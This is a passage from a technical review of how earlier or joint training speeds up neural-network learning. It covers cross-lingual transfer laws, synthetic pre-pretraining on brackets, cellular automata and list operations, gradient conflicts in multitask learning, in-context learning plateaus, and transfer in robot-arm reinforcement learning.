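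### Transfer between languages

The largest set of measurements concerns human languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. Their law also converts source data into target data. Leaving out a discount for repeated text, the effective amount of data in the target language is

D_eff = D_target + Σ τᵢDᵢ + τ_other D_other

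where Dᵢ is the amount of text in language i and τᵢ is what a token of it is worth in tokens of the target. The law gives separate weights to the three languages that most often accompanied the target in training, and one shared weight to all the rest. With the separate weights, it explained 82% of the variation in loss on mixtures of languages that the researchers had left out of the fit. With only the shared weight, it explained 66%.

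They also measured transfer between pairs of languages by time to threshold. A model trained on one language alone for 42 billion tokens sets the target loss. A bilingual model, which gets half its tokens from each of two languages, then trains until it reaches the same loss on the target language. The score is

2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs) / (42 billion)

A score of 0 means that the other language neither helped nor harmed the bilingual model, which needed 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the target language. A score of 1 would mean that tokens in the other language helped as much as those in the target language.

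Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. But a typical second language slowed learning, especially when it used a different script. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. By the formula, the bilingual models needed about 47 and 50 billion tokens of the target language, respectively, instead of 42 billion. Longpre and colleagues think shared pieces of words are a main route for transfer. They measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from related measurements, with good accuracy.

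How much language A helped language B was almost uncorrelated with how much B helped A (−0.11 over all pairs). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, while transfer between Chinese and Farsi was much stronger in one direction. This agrees with the earlier point that one task can be closer to a second than the second is to the first.

Part of the slowdown comes from the model's limited capacity, since two languages compete for the same weights, and the penalty for adding languages was smaller in larger models. According to a second fitted law, covering four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language. However, training this model takes 3.84 times as much computation as training the original, only 4% less than training four separate models of the original size.

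Longpre and colleagues also tested languages in sequence, taking models with 2 billion weights that had already trained on about 420 languages and continuing to train them on one. These models led at first, but models trained from scratch on that language overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers have no explanation for the differences. The comparison doesn't count the multilingual training, which took a trillion tokens according to the paper's appendix (the main text has a billion, apparently a slip). Anyone who had to do that training first would save nothing on a single language.

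### Source tasks without words

English and Python share some words, and related languages share many, so transfer between them could come from the shared words. A source task without words tests whether anything more abstract can transfer. The target task in the following studies is ordinary next-token prediction on text or code. Language model developers already call this stage pretraining, so they often call the wordless stage before it "pre-pretraining".

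Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of brackets for the earlier training. In a nested string such as ([{}]), brackets close in the reverse of the order in which they opened. In a looser language called k-Shuffle Dyck, with k types of bracket, pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. To predict which brackets can close next, a model has to keep track of the ones still open, however far back they are. The researchers expected a formal language to help if it had this kind of structure and transformers could learn it in a way that also works on longer strings, and k-Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions.

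In one study, researchers trained models with 160 million weights on strings of brackets and then on 665 million tokens of web text. Brackets whose pairs cross, such as ([)], worked best, and about 30 million tokens were enough. More bracket training reduced the benefit and eventually did harm. Training on random strings first left the model worse off than no preliminary training, so the gain didn't come simply from training on any data beforehand. Strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123, gave no benefit at any length of training. A model with 1 billion weights trained first on brackets needed 33% fewer tokens, including the bracket tokens, to match the final loss of a model without that preliminary training.

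Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a richer source of patterns in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to the states of the cells around it. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network computes the updates. Lee and colleagues used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell. They gave the small network new random weights for each sequence and never trained them, so each sequence follows a different rule.

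They started from a random grid, applied the rule repeatedly, and compressed the resulting sequence of grids with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. They discarded sequences that shrank to less than half their size as too repetitive. They then cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2 by 2 cells. A block can take 10⁴ = 10,000 forms, and each form became a token. The language model processed the grids in order, as it would text. Since every sequence has a new rule, the model can predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones.

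Lee and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million automaton tokens, then replaced the layers tied to the vocabulary and trained the whole model on web text, mathematics or code. In the main experiments, these models reached the final perplexity of a model trained from scratch 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, counting the automaton tokens, and finished with a perplexity 4–6% lower. In the longest run, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. The speed-up was 1.6, so it needed only about 61 billion tokens to match the model trained from scratch, and the 164 million automaton tokens replaced about 37 billion tokens of text. The saving looks much larger than the 6% gap in perplexity because loss falls slowly late in training, so a small lead takes a long time to make up.

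Preliminary training on automata also worked better than preliminary training on natural text. A model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of text, almost ten times the number of automaton tokens, ended with a perplexity about 5% higher than the automaton-trained model, which learned 1.4 times as fast. But when Lee and colleagues used the same number of tokens for each kind of data, the preliminary text gave no gain over training from scratch. Perplexity on one collection of web text was 14.66 from scratch, 14.69 after training on other web text, and 13.82 after automata. Outperforming preliminary text therefore means little more than outperforming training from scratch.

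In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used even simpler data. Each example gave short lists of symbols and an operation to perform, such as sorting a list, removing its duplicates or merging it with another. They trained models with about 124 million weights on this data, then on C4 (web text), CodeParrot (code with comments) or DeepMind-Math (school-style mathematics problems). After 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model needed only 55% of the C4 data or 67% of the CodeParrot data to match the loss of a baseline model without the procedural training. On DeepMind-Math, a model needed 86% of the data after 10.4 million procedural tokens.

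| Study | Source task | Weights | Target data for the scratch run | Share of tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Crossing brackets | 1 billion | 1.6 billion tokens, web text | 67% |
| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 1.6 billion | 32 billion, educational web text | 77% |
| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 3 billion | 98 billion, educational web text | 62% |
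| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | 124 million | 655 million, C4 | 55% |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | 1.3 billion | 6.6 billion, C4 | 66% |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | 124 million | 1 billion, CodeParrot | 67% |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | 1.3 billion | 10.5 billion, CodeParrot | 75% |

The shares for Jiang and colleagues leave out the procedural tokens, which would add at most about two percentage points. The proportional saving grew with scale in one study and shrank in the other. Model size and the amount of text changed together in both, so the table can't show which of them matters.

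### What the controls rule out

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause in very small transformers with two layers and four attention heads, the parts that look up information at earlier positions in the text. In one test, the model saw 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and had to recall its partner. After 10,000 training steps, a model trained from scratch was right 11.3% of the time, while a model first trained on nested brackets of four types was right 98.3% of the time. Training first on crossing brackets of four types, the kind that had worked best on English, didn't help, and accuracy was 7.3%. These accuracies were measured after a fixed number of steps, so the model trained from scratch might have caught up later.

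The first control shuffled the symbols within each source sequence, which destroys their order but keeps the frequency of every symbol and the amount of training the same. Accuracy on the recall task fell to 10.3%, no better than training from scratch. The benefit therefore depends on the structure of the sequences and can't be explained by symbol frequencies or extra training steps.

Another control shuffled the trained weights within each layer, as Raghu and colleagues did with image networks. On recall, the best model dropped from 98.9% to 17.2%, so larger or better-scaled weights can't account for the gain there. On sorting ten numbers, however, the shuffled model reached 94.2%, compared with 98.7% for the intact model and 82.7% for one trained from scratch. Much of the benefit for sorting may therefore come from the scale of the weights, as some of the benefit did in the image networks.

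Jiang and colleagues also noticed that a few heads in the pretrained models concentrated on very few positions. Transferring only the three most concentrated heads kept the whole benefit. To test whether concentration was enough, they trained a model from scratch with a penalty that forced three of its heads to be equally concentrated. It did much worse than the model with transferred heads. The benefit evidently depends on which positions a head attends to, not just how few.

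These controls used tiny models and artificial target tasks. Lee and colleagues ran a comparable test on web text with a model of 400 million weights. Its perplexity was 17.83 when trained from scratch and 16.32 when trained on automata first. Starting from random weights that matched only simple statistics of the automaton-trained weights lowered perplexity to 17.77, about 4% of the improvement from automata. A hand-designed starting point that imitates the attention patterns of trained transformers gave 17.81. After automaton training alone, models had 22 times as many "induction heads" as models with random weights. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, which helps a model continue any repeated pattern, in words or otherwise.

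### Attention layers or MLP layers?

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Lee and colleagues reset one kind at a time after automaton training. Resetting attention hurt later learning the most, for both web text and code. Keeping the trained MLP layers, along with the layers that rescale activity, made learning web text harder but made almost no difference for code.

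Jiang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for natural language. Models that kept only the MLP layers from procedural training did better on web text than models that kept all layers, and needed 42% of the C4 data instead of 55%. The attention layers were more useful for Java code without comments. Transferring all layers worked best for commented code and mathematics problems, which mix words with formal structure.

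The studies agree that attention matters for code but disagree about natural language. Lee and colleagues transferred all but one part of the model, while Jiang and colleagues transferred only one part and reset the rest. These tests can give different results if the layers depend on one another. The source tasks also differed, since a model trained on automata has to infer a new rule from each sequence, whereas the rule for sorting never changes.

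On the recall task, the best choice of layers to transfer depended on the source task. After training on copying lists, transferring only attention gave 99.0% accuracy and transferring the whole model gave 18.8%, so the transferred MLP layers were interfering. After training on nested brackets, transferring the whole model gave 98.3% and transferring only attention gave 11.6%. The target task and architecture were the same in both cases, so neither study shows that transferable skills in general sit in one kind of layer.

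### Would the saving last in larger runs?

The strongest evidence against a lasting gain comes from an experiment that improved the baseline. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced the automaton result with a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the spread of the random starting values in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, from 1 to 0.02. Both models improved, but the one without automaton training improved more, and the gap closed. Lee and colleagues could not have seen this in their controls, because they altered the trained weights in the body of the model and not the starting embeddings.

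When the starting values were tuned for each method, synthetic data from automata and crossing brackets still helped a model with 336 million weights that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. The advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens. Stern and colleagues also ran comparisons with the total computation fixed, so training on synthetic data left less computation for text. Text alone gave an equal or lower validation loss in every comparison, including one with 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens. Even with only 100 million tokens of distinct text, repeating it worked better than every synthetic source they tried.

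The models also lost their skill at the synthetic tasks once training on text began. Mixing the synthetic data in throughout training preserved the skill but didn't significantly improve the loss on text. This weakens the idea that the model keeps using what it learned from brackets or automata. However, Hu and colleagues found that attention heads formed during training on brackets stayed important for grammar after training on text. A head may remain useful for language after it stops working for brackets.

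Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained models of 500 million to 7 billion weights, mostly on 21 billion tokens, and compared their average scores on ten benchmarks of reading, science questions and common sense. Training first on crossing brackets raised the average by 0.8 points at 500 million weights, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Training first on ordinary text for equally long changed it by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points at the same sizes, so the extra steps weren't responsible for the gains. When they trained a model of 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens, starting with brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens.

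Source tasks raised the benchmark scores only if they also made the model better at repeating a list of words from much earlier in the text. Scores on a grammar test didn't follow this pattern, so grammar doesn't seem to be the reason for the gain. The link to repeating words fits the results on recall and induction heads. The gain remained when the share of mathematics in the target data increased 13-fold, but it fell sharply when the data contained no web text.

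Both studies may be right about what they measured. Stern and colleagues' main evidence is the loss on text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues claim better benchmark scores. A model can improve at retrieval without much change in its average loss. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting weights, the change that erased the automaton gain. Most of their comparisons also rest on a single run each, and a difference of about one point is small.

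None of these experiments went beyond 7 billion weights or about 100 billion tokens, whereas the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. If training on brackets first saves a fixed amount, 21 billion tokens would be about 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token run. If it saves a fixed proportion, the benefit would be very large. Lee and colleagues' speed-up kept growing throughout their 98-billion-token run, which favours a proportional saving, but they had not tuned the starting embeddings. Given Stern and colleagues' results, it is safer to expect a very small saving, or none, for a well-tuned model.

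## Does learning several tasks at once make each one faster to learn?

Stern and colleagues trained two tasks jointly by mixing synthetic data into text throughout training, but this did little to reduce the loss on text. In other experiments, joint training made tasks 5 to 19 times as fast to learn. Both outcomes are possible because training on each task adjusts the same hidden layers, and the adjustments for one task may help or hinder another.

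### How two tasks' gradients combine

Suppose one network learns digits (task A) and letters (task B) jointly, with a readout for each. The usual training loss is the sum of the two tasks' losses, so the gradient for the shared weights is g_A + g_B. To first order, a step changes the loss on digits, through the shared weights, by

ΔL_A = −η g_A · (g_A + g_B) = −η (|g_A|² + g_A · g_B)

The first term is the improvement from training on digits alone. The second is the effect of letters, which helps if the inner product g_A · g_B is positive and harms if it is negative. For a network with only two shared weights, let g_A = (2, 1) and η = 0.01:

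| Gradient for letters, g_B | g_A · g_B | Change in digit loss | Change in letter loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (digits alone) | – | −0.05 | – |
| (1, 2) | 4 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| (−2, 1) | −3 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| (−4, 2) | −6 | +0.01 | −0.14 |

In the last row the network gets worse at digits, because the letter gradient is both opposed and larger.

The agreeing gradients in the second row nearly double the improvement, but only because adding them makes a longer step. Averaging the two gradients instead lowers the digit loss by 0.045, slightly less than training on digits alone. With averaging, letters speed up the next step on digits only if g_A · g_B is greater than |g_A|², which means the letter gradient must be larger than the digit gradient in the direction that lowers the digit loss. This can happen when the digit loss is on a plateau and its gradient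 is tiny.

### Several readouts on one feature

In the two-weight network, the plateau arose because each weight grew slowly while the other was small. Now let k tasks share the feature weight a, each with its own readout weight bᵢ and a target strength of 1. With summed losses,

τ da/dt = Σ bᵢ(1 − abᵢ)

τ dbᵢ/dt = a(1 − abᵢ)

Every readout adds to the growth of a, and a larger a makes every readout learn faster. If all the weights start at 0.01, the time to reach 90% falls from 5.7τ for one task to 4.0τ for two and 2.8τ for four. With k tasks, learning is about √k times faster than with one. For two tasks that rely on the same input feature, this agrees with Lampinen and Ganguli's formula.

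As before, the extra tasks add signal. If we divide the total loss by the number of tasks, two tasks take 8.0τ and four take 11.3τ, both longer than training on one task alone. Four copies of one task would do exactly as well as four different tasks. The model shows how tasks can jointly build a feature, but it can't explain a speed-up when the amount of data per step is fixed, or why different tasks would help more than copies of one task.

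### Shorter plateaus in in-context learning

Experiments have found such a speed-up with a fixed amount of data. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on in-context learning, in which a model must work out a function from examples in its input. Each sequence lists up to 120 inputs with their outputs, and the model predicts each output from the pairs before it. In linear regression, for instance, the output is a weighted sum of ten inputs. The weights are random and change with every sequence, so the model can't memorise them and has to learn a procedure for inferring them.

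Each family of functions is one task. Besides linear regression, Kim and colleagues used quadratic functions, linear functions of only three inputs, linear functions passed through a simple nonlinearity, and "sparse parity", the product of two or three inputs that are each 1 or −1. Every training step used 64 sequences, divided equally among the tasks. The researchers counted the steps until the loss fell below 80% of its plateau level, averaging over all combinations of tasks and three runs of each:

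| Tasks trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | Over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

When a model trained on six tasks together, it left the plateau on linear regression 19 times as fast as when it trained on that task alone, even though linear regression made up only a sixth of each batch. By that point it had seen about 20,000 linear-regression sequences, compared with 2.3 million when it trained on the task alone. Learning finished soon after the plateau ended, so the saving wasn't lost later. The plateau also became shorter in two sequence models that aren't transformers, and in a task with words. Learning from examples which of four words to select took over 180,000 steps alone, but the plateau lasted only 3,200 steps when the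 model also learned to select from two words.

Some of the single-task times are uncertain. Kim and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and a better one might have shortened the single-task plateaus. Individual runs also varied. One model left the plateau on three-input linear functions after 7,000 steps, while the average in the main experiment was 33,800. But the times fell so steadily as tasks were added that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

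### What the tasks have in common

During the plateau, the model learns to recognise which family a sequence belongs to and gives the answer that works best on average for that family, but it doesn't use the examples to identify the particular function. Kim and colleagues suggest that learning to use the examples is the hard part, that all the tasks need this ability, and that a model learns it more easily from several tasks at once.

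To test whether the tasks share something, Kim and colleagues trained a model on one task until it left the plateau, then switched it to another. The second plateau was much shorter than in training from scratch, so the model had learned something from the first task that helped with the second. This shared ability isn't simply an induction head, the attention pattern that Lee and colleagues found in automaton-trained models. When Kim and colleagues first trained a model on a retrieval task that an induction head can solve, the other plateaus hardly shortened. They don't know what the shared ability is.

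Some mixtures help only one of the tasks. Training on sequences produced by random automata shortened the plateau for quadratic functions, but training on quadratic functions didn't shorten the plateau for automata. Kim and colleagues also suggest that the variety of natural text makes large language models easier to train. However, in the bilingual models that Longpre and colleagues tested, a second language usually slowed learning of the first, which is evidence against a general rule that variety makes training easier.

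Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derived a speed-up for linear attention, a simplified transformer layer. They studied linear regression in which the weights for each sequence come from one of two families. Some weight directions occur in both families and others in only one. The baseline draws weights from a single family that covers all of these directions evenly, with the same total signal.

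A direction that belongs to both families comes up twice as often, so its signal is twice as strong and the network learns it first. This also enlarges a weight that multiplies the signal in every direction, so the rest follow quickly. If κ is the share of directions that both families use, and the initial weights are very small, the plateau with two families lasts

(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ)

times as long as the baseline's. (The paper defines κ slightly differently, but this definition follows from its formulas for the two times.) With no overlap the ratio is 1, so there is no benefit. The best case is κ ≈ 0.17, for example when the families share two directions and have five more each, and it shortens the plateau by 17%.

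According to the formula, overlapping tasks can speed up learning without any extra signal, but the 17% reduction it predicts is far smaller than the 95% that Kim and colleagues measured for linear regression. The derivation covers only two families of linear functions and assumes a particular relation between the growth of shared and separate directions. The much larger effect in full transformers still has no quantitative explanation.

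### Why different tasks reveal more than one

A single task may not need all the features that a family of tasks shares. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that training on many tasks can recover the full set. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In their setup, the inputs have d random dimensions, but every label depends only on the signs of the input along r hidden directions, where r is much smaller than d. The tasks differ in how they turn those r signs into a yes-or-no label.

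The main assumption is that the tasks are varied enough that, for any two different patterns of signs, a randomly chosen task is equally likely to give them the same label or different labels. With two signs, z₁ and z₂, four tasks meet this condition: always answer 1, answer z₁, answer z₂, or answer z₁z₂. The patterns (+, +) and (+, −) have the same label in the first two tasks and different labels in the last two. The product of two inputs' labels, averaged over tasks, is therefore 1 if the inputs have the same pattern and 0 otherwise.

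This average affects the hidden layer because each readout starts at zero and takes one step on its own task before the hidden layer changes. The next gradient moves the hidden values of inputs that often share a label closer together, and across many tasks these are the inputs with the same signs. Training only on the task z₁ does not push the network to learn z₂.

The error in the recovered directions shrinks roughly as

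2^r · √(d/T) · (1 + √(d/n))

where T is the number of tasks and n the number of examples per task. The number of tasks therefore has to be well above 4^r · d, which is about 2,000 for three hidden directions in 32 dimensions. Once the network has these features, it can learn any new task that depends on the same signs from a number of examples that doesn't grow with d. With untrained features, or after pretraining on a single task, the number of examples or hidden units needed can grow exponentially with d.

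Collins and colleagues ran a simulation with 32 dimensions and three hidden directions, in which they divided a fixed number of examples among more and more tasks. The network recovered the directions more accurately as the number of tasks grew, so the benefit came from the variety of tasks and not from extra data. The theorem concerns a special training schedule and the data needed for a later task. It doesn't show that the original tasks reach a given accuracy in fewer steps.

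Kim and colleagues found that learning started faster in a similar network with several outputs that depended on the same hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined the features in clearly different ways than when they all used similar combinations. Both cases had the same number of outputs, so the speedup came from the difference between tasks, unlike in the two-weight model.

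### Reusing patterns of activity

In a recurrent network, the hidden values at each moment depend on the current input and on the hidden values a moment earlier, so a feature shared between tasks can be a pattern of change over time. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained such networks on 15 tasks adapted from experiments on people and animals. A cue indicates which task to perform. In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it through a delay, and then responds in that direction. In another, MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction.

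The networks used the same "dynamical motifs" for tasks with steps in common. To remember a direction, for example, their activity settled on a ring of stable states, with one position for each direction. Networks nearly ten times larger also shared motifs, so a shortage of units wasn't the reason. Silencing a group of units impaired the tasks that used its motif and left most others intact. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) examines a network trained on 15 such tasks, which also has a ring-like memory.

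To test whether motifs speed up later learning, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on the other 14 tasks, then on MemoryAnti with every weight frozen except the 256 from the new task's cue. The networks could therefore learn only by reusing patterns they already had, and they learned quickly. Networks first trained on just two tasks learned about as quickly if one task required responding in the opposite direction and the other required remembering. When neither task required the opposite response, the networks learned much more slowly or failed to learn.

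Networks with no earlier training also learned slowly or failed, but this is a weak baseline because training only 256 cue weights can do little in a random network. A fairer baseline is a new network for each task, with all its weights trained. Pretrained networks still improved faster at first on nearly all the tasks, but they did worse on two matching tasks whose motifs no other task used.

### Which tasks to train together

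Which tasks a model trains on can matter more than how many. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on up to 16 tasks with whole numbers, then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of subtracting one. A model trained on eight tasks, including adding one, reached 72% accuracy. Without that task, accuracy was 17%. A model trained on 16 tasks, again including adding one, reached 21% after the same total number of training steps, which gave it half as many examples of each task. With twice as much training, it reached 36%. These figures are averages of three runs and measure accuracy after a little fine-tuning, which is related to learning speed but isn't the same thing.

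Researchers have tried to identify in advance which tasks to train together. Standley, Zamir and colleagues showed in 2020 that whether joint training helps depends on which tasks are combined. Trying every group takes a lot of compute, so in 2021 Fifty, Amid and colleagues estimated the effects from a single joint run by measuring how a gradient step on one task changed the loss on another. The inner product g_A · g_B predicts this change.

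*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a method for grouping tasks that had lower losses than training all tasks together in most comparisons. On one dataset, training in four groups reduced the loss from 4.20 to 3.89, while a method that corrects conflicting gradients reduced it to 4.19. But grouping also means that fewer tasks share each set of hidden layers, so the gain may not come only from choosing the right tasks to train together.

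### Do methods for resolving conflicts help?

An alternative to separating tasks is to change how their gradients are combined. The best-known method is PCGrad, from 2020. *CRLoMTL* (2026) describes PCGrad as projecting gradients whose inner product is negative, which removes the part of each that opposes the other. In the last row of the table above, g_A = (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1.6), and g_B = (−4, 2) becomes (−1.6, 3.2). A gradient descent step using the sum of the new gradients lowers the digit loss by 0.032 instead of raising it by 0.01, and still lowers the letter loss, by 0.128.

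The sum of the projected gradients is (−0.8, 4.8), which equals 2.2g_A + 1.3g_B. So with two tasks, the projection only gives each task a weight, which is recalculated at every step. Fixed weights can do something similar. For example, counting the digit loss twice and the letter loss once lowers the digit loss by 0.04 and the letter loss by 0.08.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) reported in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that a plain sum of the task losses, with standard techniques against overfitting, matched or beat specialised multi-task methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached the same conclusion for sums with well-chosen weights on language and vision tasks, and attributed some of the gains previously reported for specialised methods to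 poorly tuned baselines.

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tested 16 methods, including the plain sum, and took the best ones on to harder problems. They compared each joint network's final performance with that of separate networks, one per task. For their fixed weights, they used the values that a specialised method had settled on:

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed, chosen weights | Best specialised method |
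|---|---|---|---|
| Name one digit and redraw another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Three tasks on street scenes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did much worse on all three problems, but fixed weights came close to the best method. On the molecules, every joint network did far worse than separate networks, so better weighting reduced the interference but did not remove it.

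Gama and Grassi suggest that the similarity between task gradients indicates when equal weights are enough. The average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient was about 0.7 on problems where equal weights did well, 0.45 on the harder street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules. But the number of tasks also affects this measure. If k gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√k with their mean, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for eleven. The low value for molecules could therefore occur without any conflict between the gradients.

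*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that, in linear networks too small to fit every task, some of the best compromises between tasks can't be reached with any choice of fixed weights. Finding good weights also usually takes several training runs, which *AutoScale* (2025) tries to reduce to one. However, *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that conflicts between tasks are often weak, in which case methods designed to resolve them can reduce performance.

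The optimizer can undo much of the correction. Adam and similar optimizers typically take 90% of each update's direction from earlier steps and 10% from the new gradient. In *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that this averaging pulled a corrected update away from the direction that suited both tasks. Turning off the averaging improved seven of eight combinations of correction method and Adam-type optimizer, some only slightly. With Muon, a newer optimizer, turning it off made all four correction methods perform much worse.

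A well-tuned weighted sum of the task losses is therefore hard to outperform, and a specialised method is mainly useful when tuning the weights would take too much compute. Nearly all of this evidence concerns final performance, so it doesn't show which approach learns fastest.

### Doing two tasks at the same moment

A network that learns two tasks together cannot always perform them at the same time. A network with two readouts can identify a digit and its colour in one pass, because both readouts use the same hidden values. But suppose a picture shows two digits and a cue indicates which one to identify. The network could learn a single digit detector and switch it between left and right. Every example would then train the same weights, but the detector could process only one digit at a time. Two separate detectors could identify both digits at once, though each would learn only from examples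 on its own side.

*A Quantitative Approach to Predicting Representational Learning and Performance in Neural Networks* (Pyle, Musslick and colleagues, 2023) describes how shared representations make similar tasks faster to learn, but may cause conflict if the network performs those tasks simultaneously. Each task connects one aspect of the input, such as colour or shape, to one kind of response, such as speech or a hand movement, and the networks sometimes have to perform two tasks in a single pass. Pyle and colleagues use the tangent kernel, added up over training, to predict whether a network will develop shared or separate representations. Small initial weights encourage sharing, because the tasks' representations then start out nearly the same and differ only where training separates them.

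## Does earlier training speed up reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent collects its own data by acting, so earlier training affects what the agent experiences as well as how quickly it learns from each experience. This gives earlier training an extra way to help or harm, compared with a task like learning to read letters, where a network sees the same pictures whether it starts from digit features or from random weights.

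### Policies, rewards and values

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) use a racing game as an example of reinforcement learning in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The state is what the player can see, and perhaps the car's speed. The actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The reward is 1 for finishing the track and 0 otherwise, and each attempt is called an episode. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In most of the agents below, the policy is a neural network.

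The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards with each later step discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, finishing after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and finishing after 200 steps is worth 0.13, so the agent has a reason to hurry. The value function is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

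Many agents train two networks, an actor for the policy and a critic for the value function. The actor learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. The critic learns from its temporal-difference error, the difference between its estimate Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

An agent that has learned to recognise the edges of one race track can reuse the same visual features on another track, just as an image classifier can reuse features on new images. It can also reuse skills, such as braking before a bend, and its estimates of which situations are likely to lead to reward. Earlier training also changes how the agent explores, meaning which actions it tries when it doesn't yet know their results. An agent can learn about a reward only after reaching it, so behaviour that reaches the reward at all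 may be the most useful thing to carry over.

### The wait for a first reward

Suppose a robot earns a reward only if it reaches a drawer, opens it, takes out a cup and puts the cup on a shelf. If random actions complete each step one time in ten, a random policy succeeds in one episode out of 10,000. If earlier training taught the robot to complete each of the first three steps 80% of the time, and it still does the last step at random, its chance of success is 0.8³ × 0.1, or about one in 20.

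If each episode succeeds with probability p, the expected wait for the first success is 1/p episodes:

| | Random policy | Pretrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per episode | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected episodes until the first reward | 10,000 | 20 |
| Expected rewards in 1,000 episodes | 0.1 | 50 |
| Chance of any reward in 1,000 episodes | 9.5% | Almost 100% |

The wait matters because little useful learning happens before it ends. In REINFORCE, the simplest method for training a policy directly, each episode changes the weights by

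w ← w + η R ∇ ln π

where R is the return and π is the probability of the actions the agent took. If R is zero, the weights don't move, and the next episode is as unlikely to succeed as the last. With a budget of 1,000 episodes, the random policy has a 90% chance of learning nothing, while the pretrained one gets about 50 successes to learn from. Earlier training can therefore decide whether the agent learns the task at all.

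Both agents still have to turn occasional successes into reliable ones, so a 500-fold shorter wait for the first reward doesn't make learning as a whole 500 times as fast. The shorter wait is also separate from the speed-up through the tangent kernel, because the agent has nothing to correct before the first reward.

The same calculation shows how earlier training can do harm. If it taught the robot to avoid drawers, the chance of success could fall well below one in 10,000.

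### Robot arms with and without transfer

In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition*, He, Romero-Cano and colleagues (2026) measured time to threshold on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a point, push an object to a target, slide it there, or pick it up and place it, with or without an obstacle. They copied only the critics' first layer from the source task. The critics' other layers and the whole actor started with random weights, and they then trained every layer on the target task.

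| Target task | Source tasks | Success threshold | Steps with transfer | Steps from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, obstacle | Reach | 70% | About 100,000 | 500,000–700,000 |
| Slide, obstacle | Reach, then push | 80% | 400,000–600,000 | 2.2–2.6 million |
| Pick and place | Reach | 90% | 650,000–700,000 | 700,000–750,000 |
| Reach | Push, or pick and place | 80% | 4,000–5,000 | 6,000–7,000 |
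| Pick and place, obstacle | Reach | 70% | 1.5–1.6 million | About 1.3 million |

Transfer made pushing and sliding past an obstacle roughly five times as fast to learn, or slightly more. Reaching, the source task for pushing, takes only 20,000 steps to train, so transfer still saves time when those steps are counted. Sliding also takes fewer steps overall with transfer, about 1.5 million including about a million for its source tasks. But learning to push first doesn't save time on reaching, because it takes a million steps and saves only about 2,000.

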